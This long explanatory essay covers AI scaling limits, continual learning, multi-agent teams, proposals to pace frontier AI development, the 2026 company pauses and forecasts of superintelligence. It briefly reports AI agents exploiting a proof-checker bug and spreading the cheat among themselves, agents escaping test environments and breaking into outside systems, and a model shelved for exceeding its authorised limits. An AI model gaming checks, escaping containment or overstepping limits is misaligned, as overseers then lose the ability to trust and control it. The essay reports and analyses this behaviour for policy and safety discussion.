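It is much harder to estimate how much more capable this growth would make AI. If each equal step in capability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, capability rises by one step a year. If capability rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows tenfold every year. Genewein and colleagues think either could be true, or anything in between.

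Researchers do know how computing power affects a model's error in predicting text. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Toby Ord says that halving the remaining error takes a million times as much computing power. If $E$ is the error and $C$ the computing power, this means roughly:

$$E \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Error scales with computing power raised to the power of −0.05, so a million times as much computing power cuts the error by about half. Ten times as much cuts it by only about 11%. If computing power grows tenfold every year, halving the error takes six years. Ord considers this a bad relationship, even though it has held over many orders of magnitude.

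But a small improvement in predicting text can make a model much more capable. If past trends hold, a tenfold increase in effective compute would add about 15 points to Epoch's capability index, more than a year of progress at the average rate since GPT-4. Nobody knows which score would correspond to superintelligence, or whether abilities the benchmarks don't measure would improve at the same rate.

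Extra computing power also helps little if a system uses it badly. Genewein and colleagues give the example of chess programs, which don't examine every possible continuation. They became strong because programmers found better ways to decide which moves were worth examining. New ideas may likewise be needed to make good use of more hardware.

### Toby Ord's case for a slowdown

Many recent gains came from letting models reason for longer before they answer. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, this extra thinking time accounts for more than two thirds of the improvement in reasoning models. Developers can increase thinking time quickly while it is short, but once it takes up much of the available hardware, it can grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

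Reinforcement learning has a similar limit. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of computing power for initial training and 10 for reinforcement learning. Raising the 10 to 100 increases the total from 110 to 200, which is less than double. Another tenfold increase raises the total to 1,100, more than five times as much, and the next raises it to 10,100, about nine times as much.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (February 2026), Ord estimated that reinforcement learning could grow about tenfold before it matched the initial training, and tenfold again with computing power companies already had. He therefore expected only a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He added that reinforcement learning improves only abilities that developers can grade automatically and care enough to train, so benchmarks overstate progress in other abilities.

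The strong results of 2026 don't refute this forecast, because most of the slowdown was supposed to come later. But there are two good replies to it. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series* calculates that effective compute would still grow tenfold every 1.6 years if AI investment only kept pace with the economy, since better algorithms and hardware alone multiply effective compute by about 4.2 a year. The essay also suggests that a $100,000 query might solve an open research problem that a $100 query could not, in which case a small rise in ability would be worth a huge rise in cost. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make it more plausible that a small rise in ability can put such problems within reach.

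Even without progress towards superintelligence, AI could remain moderately capable for a long time and still transform the economy as computing costs fall. Genewein and colleagues estimate that these costs fall fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They call the result "cognitive industrialization", in which today's most expensive AI work becomes cheap and widely available.

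### Money, chips, electricity and data

Spending cannot grow by a factor of 2.5 a year for much longer. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that the four companies' planned investment was up 77% on the year before. If $725 billion grew 2.5 times a year for five years, it would reach about $71 trillion, more than half of the world's current annual output. At 77% a year, it would reach about $13 trillion. AI would have to earn enormous sums to justify even the smaller amount.

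The figures for 2026 are already below the long-term trend, though they aren't exactly comparable because the four companies' investment includes buildings and equipment unrelated to AI. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, took in $96.2 billion in the quarter to 26 July, 106% more than a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (August 2026). The slower growth changes the estimate only modestly. If spending grew by a factor of 1.77 a year instead of 2.5, effective compute would still grow about eightfold a year.

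A surplus of hardware may have helped AI grow quickly at first. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) compares this with the World Wide Web, which spread fast because many homes and offices already had computers and modems. AI companies now face a hardware shortage. Adding chips is not always enough, because in very large systems, Genewein and colleagues warn, chips can spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

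Electricity limits growth in computing power because power stations and transmission lines take years to build. The largest operating AI data centre, xAI's Colossus 2, has a capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. That is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. A site with ten times as many chips of the same kind would need about ten reactors.

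Developers may also run out of good training text later this decade. They can have models write more, but models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output stop improving and can get worse. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) argues that the real shortage is of independent evidence that a text is true. Mathematics and games provide such evidence. For example, DeepMind's AlphaZero played against itself, used search to find better moves than its network first suggested, and trained the network on those moves. Developers have no comparable way to generate millions of reliable examples of good management.

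### Why models stop learning after training

More computing power alone would not let models with fixed weights form lasting memories. People keep acquiring lasting knowledge and skills from experience, which is called continual learning.

The main technical difficulty is catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a network spreads its knowledge across its weights, so training it on something new overwrites part of that knowledge. Researchers first observed this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large language models. The brain avoids it partly by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus, in patterns that barely overlap, while the neocortex changes gradually. *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that forgetting gets worse as language models get larger, so scaling may not help.

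Companies also have practical reasons to keep the weights fixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that benchmark reports, safety tests and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights, so any change to the weights invalidates all three. Gabe Goodhart, an engineer at IBM, says in the company's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* that a model that kept learning could behave differently for different users. Even a perfect technical solution might therefore take time to reach customers.

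Models also need far more examples than people do, a weakness that researchers call low sample efficiency. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, from August 2025, notes that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, whereas Waymo's self-driving cars had logged millions of hours and were still working towards driving on motorways and in snow. The comparison is slightly unfair because the teenager has already spent years learning how people and objects move, but even 16 years is only about 140,000 hours, including sleep.

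Low sample efficiency matters more as tasks get longer. In reinforcement learning, the only feedback from each attempt may be whether it succeeded or failed. A model can attempt a one-minute task 1,440 times a day, but a month-long project only 12 times a year. AI can do some projects much faster than people, but not those that involve waiting for customers or laboratory results.

Second Thoughts also doubted that models could pick up a truly new idea from examples in a conversation, because they did badly on abstract puzzles. GPT-6 Astra's efficient play in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against this, although the model cannot turn what it learns in a game into a permanent skill.

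### How well the workarounds perform

Developers compensate for fixed weights with long contexts (the full record of the model's earlier work), saved notes, periodic retraining and retrieval. In retrieval, a program searches a large store of documents or memories and gives the model the relevant passages. Long contexts require a lot of computation. In a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, part of the computation grows with the square of the text's length, so making the text ten times longer can make that part a hundred times larger.

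*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these workarounds. In one of its six areas, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have obscure names, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. The agent may search the database up to 15 times per question and scores higher if it needs fewer searches, so an agent that learns how the database works should improve. Halfway through, the names and formats change, so the agent also has to discard old knowledge.

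To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system with its earlier experience and again from a fresh start. They calculated the gain like this:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{r_{\text{experienced}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\text{max}} - r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

Here $r$ is the average score and $r_{\text{max}}$ is the highest possible score. If the maximum is 1, a system that scored 0.40 from a fresh start and 0.55 with experience would have a gain of 25%.

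The best result, a gain of 25.4%, was close to this example. Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved it by keeping the full record. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad and only 8.6% with ACE, a more elaborate memory system that cost the most to run. Agents often held on to wrong beliefs they had formed early, even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

These results show that current memory tools are poor, but they don't measure how far models are from people. Asawa and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the best possible way to learn many of these tasks, so 25.4% is not a percentage of human learning ability. The tested models also date from early 2026. More tests of this kind are appearing. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (November 2026) extends them to machine-learning research, where an agent could use what it learned in one project to plan the next.

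### Attempts to let models keep learning

Other researchers change the weights directly. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained Qwen3 models on twenty facts, one after another, and tested whether they could still use the earlier ones. When a model stopped using a fact, its weights sometimes still made the correct statement more probable than before. Some forgetting may therefore be a failure to retrieve knowledge that is still there, which might be easier to fix than a complete loss. But an employee learns far more than twenty separate facts in a new job.

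Several methods reduce forgetting. Developers can mix old examples into the new training or limit how much the update changes the weights. Geeky Gadgets' *Why AI Models Forget & How MIT Fixed It With Knowledge Retention* describes a method in which one copy of a model, the student, learns from the reasoning of another copy, the teacher, as well as from the correct answers. The student reportedly forgets less, but the training takes more computing power.

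Google's Nested Learning divides a network into parts that change at different speeds, rather like the brain. Google reported that a prototype, Hope, did better than a standard transformer on tests of language and common sense. According to IBM, Goodhart thinks the method reduces interference with earlier learning but does not solve forgetting. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a robotics project whose researchers include Yann LeCun. The project's system adjusts its model of the world while it plans, for example when an object is lighter than expected.

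*In-Cell Learning* addresses the commercial problem by proposing a way for a model to keep learning while the released file stays the same, so that earlier tests would still apply to the file. Its argument has eight steps, one of which is still open according to the paper itself.

Experts disagreed in 2025 about how long a full solution would take. Transformer reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel didn't expect one within a few years, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought the problem was easier than it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The flagship models of December 2026 still have fixed weights, so Douglas seems to have been too optimistic, unless he would count better notes and longer contexts as a solution.

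### Will language models reach a plateau?

Some researchers think language models will never reach human-level AI, however much computing power they get. LeCun said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling ..." Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, also doubts that scale is enough. It adds there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon.

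In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would yield AGI. This is weaker evidence against AGI arriving soon than it looks, because "current approaches" have changed. Genewein and colleagues also see broad agreement that today's methods are insufficient, but think developers may add the missing parts gradually, as they did with reasoning and tools.

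Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, gives a more careful version of the argument. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, he predicted that language models would plateau before they could transform the world, but in June 2026 he added that he regretted the word "plateau". He now compares language models to chess programs, which get better every year but will never take over the world. A perfect chess program could score at most 50% on a test that was half chess puzzles and half sports trivia. Similarly, he thinks language models may keep improving at some things but will always be bad at others that are essential.

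Byrnes expects superintelligence to come from another method, which *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* calls "brain-like AGI". He thinks 10 or 20 years is long enough to invent such a method and scale it up, so he doesn't conclude that superintelligence is far away. He keeps many of his reasons to himself because he fears they could help someone build dangerous AI. This may be responsible, but it means other researchers can't check those reasons.

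Byrnes does make one argument public, in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. A language model first learns to imitate text, but imitation does not teach it to change as a person does over months of experience. In his view, a longer context doesn't help, because the necessary process is too different from anything the model can represent. A developer could write a program that collected new data and retrained the model in a loop, but then the program would be doing the learning. Byrnes leaves open whether such a system could work. His argument is a good reason not to expect continual learning to appear by itself, but it is weak against systems that combine a language model with a retraining program.

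The 2026 results refute the prediction that language models were about to stop improving, and weaken the claim that they can only repeat familiar patterns. But they don't refute Byrnes's revised claim, because the new proofs and game scores don't show that a model can learn a job over a year. His claim would be easier to test if he listed the abilities he expects language models will never have.

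*But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, answers that AI researchers are good at overcoming obstacles. Programs could not recognise a cat, play Go or hold a conversation until new methods solved each problem. This record is a good reason to expect further breakthroughs, but not to expect them quickly. Computers took almost two decades longer to beat top players at Go than at chess, and catastrophic forgetting has been a problem for much longer than that.

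### The abstraction barrier

A deeper problem may be that models can't invent new concepts. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier and credit the idea to their coauthor Alexander Lerchner. Models learn from text in which people have already turned their experience into concepts such as force and cause. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't discover such concepts, because discovering them takes an agent that experiences the physical world and connects it to symbols.

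Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it written before Isaac Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. If they are right, current models might be superhuman only in speed and memory, and would still depend on people for new ideas.

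The thought experiment is less damaging than it seems, because almost no human would pass the test either. Many people worked for more than two centuries to get from Newton to Einstein, using telescopes, experiments and each other's work. A fairer test would give many copies of the model instruments and a long time. Mathematics is also a difficult case for the strong form of the hypothesis, since mathematicians can develop new concepts without physical experiments. Claude's part in proving the Riemann hypothesis is some evidence that models can go beyond known methods, but it is not conclusive, because Alpöge supplied the central ideas.

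Even if AI can invent concepts, it still has to find out which ones describe the real world. In chemistry and biology, that can require slow experiments, because simulations of many reactions and organisms are not yet accurate enough.

### When more agents help

If individual systems stopped improving near human level, developers could still run millions of them. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI groups might need fewer layers of management than human organisations, because an AI chief executive could talk to every employee. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel expects that within a decade or two there will be billions of human-like intelligences that copy themselves and merge what they learn.

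Experiments with groups of AI agents have had mixed results so far. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget the same.

| Task | Organisation of the team | Performance compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
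| Financial analysis | a coordinator assigns and checks the work | +80.8% |
| Searching the web | agents talk directly to each other | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game | all four kinds of team | −39% to −70% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents, because one can study a company's sales while another studies its debts. In the planning game, each step depends on the ones before, so agents that split the work have to explain their progress to each other in short messages. These messages leave things out and use up part of the budget.

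Teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks that the single agent already got right more than 45% of the time. This matters more for saving money than for superintelligence, which depends on tasks that single agents fail. The results also come from a fixed budget, whereas a developer with more hardware would add agents without giving each one less time to think. Finally, the statistical model behind these results explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, which is too little to predict what a million agents would do.

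Communication gets harder as a group grows. If every agent talks to every other, $n$ agents form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so ten agents form 45 pairs and 10,000 form almost 50 million. Li and Gu (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, found that adding identical agents brought diminishing returns and eventually made performance worse. They attribute this to coordination overhead, not just to the length of the text the agents had to read. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (November 2026) found that a clear structure helps control this overhead. A single coordinator needs only 10,000 connections to manage 10,000 agents, but it can become a bottleneck.

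Mistakes also add up. Ding and Wang calculate that an agent with a 90% chance of success at each of six steps completes all six only 53% of the time. At 80% per step, it does so 26% of the time. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, teams whose members worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a coordinator that checked the work.

Identical copies are also bad at catching each other's mistakes. Suppose each of 11 agents answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right about 99% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time, and adding copies would not help. Developers can give copies different instructions or mix models from different companies, but models that learned from similar data may still make some of the same mistakes.

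Bad behaviour can spread through a group too. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures. One found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. Others soon copied the trick, and many agents worked together to cheat. Some objected, tried to warn the organisers and started a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

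Many copies would become far more useful if models had continual learning. Second Thoughts points out that people who finish one part of a project understand the rest of it better, whereas an agent loses its insights if the harness discards its memory after each part. Copies that could pool their skills would avoid this loss. But merging their skills might be difficult, because the changes to a model's weights from learning accountancy could conflict with those from learning therapy. Merging could also leak clients' secrets.

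### Delays and dead ends

Shortages of money, chips and electricity would probably delay superintelligence by years but not prevent it. If spending stopped growing but algorithms kept improving, a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take less than two years longer. If algorithms also improved more slowly, the delay could exceed ten years. A shortage of text matters little for tasks where a computer can check a model's answers, but it could delay progress on other tasks by years. Problems coordinating many agents are also more likely to delay superintelligence than to prevent it, since developers can keep experimenting with better ways to organise the agents.

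A missing ability is more serious. If language models can never acquire lasting skills or form new concepts, larger models and every copy will have the same weakness. Notes and other tools might compensate for poor memory, but nothing comparable exists for an inability to form concepts. Either weakness could prevent scaling and copying today's kind of model from producing superintelligence, though a new learning method might still remove it.

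Genewein and colleagues also warn that once AI is better than the people who assess it, those people may be unable to tell a brilliant answer from a persuasive mistake. This problem could affect any method. A proof checker avoids it in mathematics, but nobody has an equivalent for judging a government's economic policy or a company's ten-year plan.

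## Could companies and governments delay superintelligence?

Companies and governments could also deliberately prolong the period of moderate capability. Around the end of July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use "pacing" to mean controlling when anyone in a country, or a group of countries, develops AI above a certain level. Unlike a complete pause, pacing lets development continue.

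### The case for taking longer

Supporters of a slowdown argue that AI may become superintelligent before people know how to control it. Researchers need time to work out how to give AI systems the intended goals (alignment), monitor them and protect their weights from theft. Governments need time to write laws and train inspectors. Moderately capable models suit this work because people can still study their mistakes and shut them down, and because the models can do some of the work. The argument became more urgent in the summer of 2026, after AI agents escaped from test environments and broke into outside systems.

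OpenAI paused training in September and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. This is good evidence that current AI can improve security, where a successful escape is easy to recognise. It is weaker evidence that current AI can help with alignment, because nobody has a comparable test for whether a superintelligence would have the right goals.

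People who want a slowdown disagree about how long it should last. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for "an extra year or two" in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and calls stopping or pausing development both infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international agreement.

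Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts his optimism about alignment more than he argues for it. The complaint is fair, because how long a delay needs to be depends on whether that optimism is justified. A year or two could make a big difference if alignment mostly requires careful engineering, but no one can say how long is enough if it requires scientific discoveries that nobody has made yet.

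### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describe the measures they took in August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI ended its September pause. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* covers the measures Anthropic announced on 30 November.

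| Company | What it stopped or delayed | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | two weeks, announced on 18 August |
| OpenAI | its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | until 28 August |
| Anthropic | outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | several weeks, announced on 31 August |
| OpenAI | training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
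| OpenAI | the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | cancelled, as the press reported on 28 September |
| Anthropic | the initial training of its next model | at least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training, as an experiment |

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

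These pauses had little visible effect on the frontier as a whole. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, while OpenAI's training was paused, and all three big US developers released new flagship models in November. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage of the new essay in which Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because the US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But such small gaps also limit how much one company can delay the frontier by stopping alone. If a developer with a two-month lead stopped permanently, its nearest rival would reach the same point two months later and then move past it.

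Outsiders also cannot easily check such pauses. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. But it says something probably did move, because Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in a prospectus filed on 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following.

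### What a slowdown would have to limit

To delay every frontier developer, a rule has to restrict something they all need. The simplest target is large training runs. Each one occupies a huge number of chips for months, so an inspector with access to a company's records could easily detect it. However, a ban on large runs would still let developers improve existing models with more reinforcement learning, better harnesses and small experiments.

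Governments can also restrict chips, as the United States does with its export controls on China. A data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide, but small shipments of chips are easy to hide. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* mentions smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent from foreign cloud providers. Limits on new chips also take time to work because developers keep the chips they already have.

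*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes restricting what companies do with their chips. In its example, the share of a company's computing power used to make AI more capable falls from 64% to about 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. The rest is used for safety research and misuse checks, or sits idle.

The company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, what data it used and how long it ran. It would then classify each job, add up the hours and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the totals. The report would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company had classified as unrelated to capabilities, so that others could judge whether it had done so honestly.

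On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen admit that this basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company could run forbidden experiments on chips it rents elsewhere, or label capabilities research as safety research. They think extra checks could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research could be using 21%, which is 40% more than it reported.

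Another approach is to limit how quickly AI can help build its successor. Amodei wants a law that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve future models. A 90-day wait would allow at most about four rounds of self-improvement a year, however fast the research became. Ord's result implies that this limit would rule out infinite growth, though growth could still be very fast.

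The same logs could help verify the waiting period, since they would show which model launched which research jobs. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every limit on AI research needs such records, because a company could otherwise break the rule on unmonitored chips. The hardest cases are projects that improve both safety and capabilities. Anthropic exempts safety work from its 14-day wait and decides for itself what qualifies. Larsen and Dean would count any project that improves capabilities as capabilities research, which is stricter but could discourage useful safety work.

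On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed direct limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safeguards improved. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that always splits its probability equally among ten continuations has a perplexity of 10.

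Perplexity is easy to measure, but it misses much of what matters, because reinforcement learning and better tools can make a model far more useful for AI research without improving its prediction of ordinary text. OpenAI accepts that testers would need other evaluations too, but METR already finds it hard to measure the best models.

### How much time each limit might buy

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project have estimated the effect of several limits. The estimates are medians with very wide uncertainty.

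| Limit | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One developer postpones initial training by six weeks but continues other research | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait before new models may improve later ones | 2 weeks until AI research is fully automated; 4 weeks until nearly all white-collar work is |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months until AI research is fully automated; 3.5–5 months until nearly all white-collar work is |
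| Capabilities research limited to 15% of computing power from January 2027 | about a year until an intelligence explosion |

The figures for the waiting periods assume that developers observe them until superintelligence is reached. The 60- to 90-day figures also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The group expects automated research to dramatically speed up progress very soon. If it is wrong, waiting periods would cause less delay but would also be less necessary.

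A rough calculation supports the one-year figure. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that 3.5 times as much computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast. On the same curve, cutting the share of computing power used for capabilities research from 64% to 15% would slow that research by a factor of about 2.1, so a year's work would take a little over two years. The delay would be much shorter if developers were only six months of work from an intelligence explosion, and longer if they were several years away.

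A common objection to pauses is that progress can accumulate while they last, as the first row of the table illustrates. Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during its six-week delay, so the next model will start with better methods and perhaps more chips. A longer pause could make progress more abrupt. Suppose developers stopped all large training runs for a year while hardware and algorithms kept improving at the rates Genewein and colleagues estimate. The first run afterwards could use about 11 times as much effective compute as the last one before the pause. People would then face a year's progress at once, with no intermediate models to study first.

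Limiting research as well as training would reduce this problem, because fewer new methods would be waiting for use. But Larsen and Dean's proposal would leave companies with many chips serving customers, which they could quickly switch back to research when the limit ended. Regulators would therefore have to raise the limit gradually. An abrupt catch-up could undo some of the delay, though it would not necessarily bring superintelligence earlier than if there had been no pause.

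### Would China overtake the United States?

Opponents of a US slowdown say that China would keep developing AI. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are about six to seven months behind American ones. If US developers worked at half speed for a year while China kept its pace, they would lose six months of progress, nearly their whole lead.

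China might not keep its pace, however, because its developers learn so much from American models. They train on these models' answers, copy methods that have already worked and buy the same training data later at a lower price. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If US companies waited six more months before releasing new models, Chinese developers would also have to wait for them, so the gap might hardly change. This delay would protect the US lead better than limits on computing power would, but it would not slow progress inside US companies.

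Another reason Parrack gives for thinking the United States could slow down without falling behind is that it has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. He estimates that a leading US company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, so it could divert more than two thirds of its computing power away from research and still have as much left as its rival. A slower pace would also give US companies time to protect their models from theft.

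These arguments are convincing for a delay of months, but less so for a delay of several years. They depend on export controls and good security, which US companies don't yet have. Chinese progress may also become less dependent on American models. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data others extract from its models by 90 to 99%. If that lasts, the US lead may grow, but a US slowdown would then do less to slow China.

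A delay of many years would therefore probably need an agreement with China. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks such an agreement could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War. Inspectors can count missiles, but counting chips wouldn't show whether a country was complying, because the same chip can serve customers one day and run forbidden research the next.

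### The cost of waiting

Delay could also postpone new medicines and other benefits, mainly those that depend on discoveries only more capable systems could make. People would keep the AI they already have under pacing, and in Larsen and Dean's example, the computing power available to customers rises by a factor of about 2.7.

About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of roughly 8 billion. If superintelligence could prevent all of those deaths, each year of delay would result in the deaths of up to 0.75% of humanity. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Geoffrey Hinton puts that risk at 10 to 20%, according to Common Dreams, so on his estimate the delay would have to eliminate only about 4 to 8% of that risk. Someone who puts the risk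 at 0.1% would reject the delay on the same calculation.

### Political support and resistance

In early September, Altman told OpenAI staff that the company was open to slowing down, possibly together with others, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). But on 15 September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed to Meta's delay of its Muse model as an example of caution, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

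President Donald Trump vowed on 29 September never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). That day, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee at each company, but it is voluntary and doesn't limit the speed of development. Four days earlier, the US government had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a regular dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). These arrangements could help build trust for a later agreement, but neither government has promised to slow down.

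Others want to ban superintelligence altogether. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, the bill would ban developing and deploying superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place, and create an agency to oversee AI.

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that the next year would be very important. He asked the industry to take "meaningfully different actions". Outlook India rightly treats this as one executive's assessment rather than proof. The statistician Will Fithian objected that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that the government should force it to.

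In his November essay, Amodei goes further and calls for a law that would bind every US developer. Besides the waiting period, he proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators who work inside each company. The government could also block dangerous releases and training. Such a law would remove the main weakness of voluntary pauses, which is that competitors don't have to join them.

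Congress may be more willing to act after the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections. But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Voters may slow AI sooner by opposing data centres near their homes. Mint's *2 things that could hit the brakes on the AI boom* describes this opposition and a growing shortage of finance as the new obstacles to AI investment. Fewer data centres would slow the growth of computing power, but developers could still use their existing chips for automated research.

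## How long do forecasters expect until superintelligence?

Most published forecasts estimate when AI will reach human level but don't cover the takeoff, the period between human-level AI and superintelligence. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2050 may therefore expect superintelligence in 2051 or in 2080. Forecasters also disagree about what counts as human-level AI, and their central dates for it range from 2027 to 2116.

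### The expert panel's date of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert put AGI at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047.

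Their definition of AGI is demanding, and no single person comes near meeting it. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful mental tasks in that occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. An AI that beat excellent lawyers, accountants and programmers but not excellent diplomats would not qualify.

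AGI counts as having arrived only when more than half of the panel agree that it exists, and the 2050 median applies only if that happens before 2100. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it does happen by then, the panel gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, which would put the 50% point around 2057. This is approximate, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

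The panel's short-term forecasts were too cautious. When the survey opened, the record for METR's 80% time horizon on software tasks was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR published a value of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

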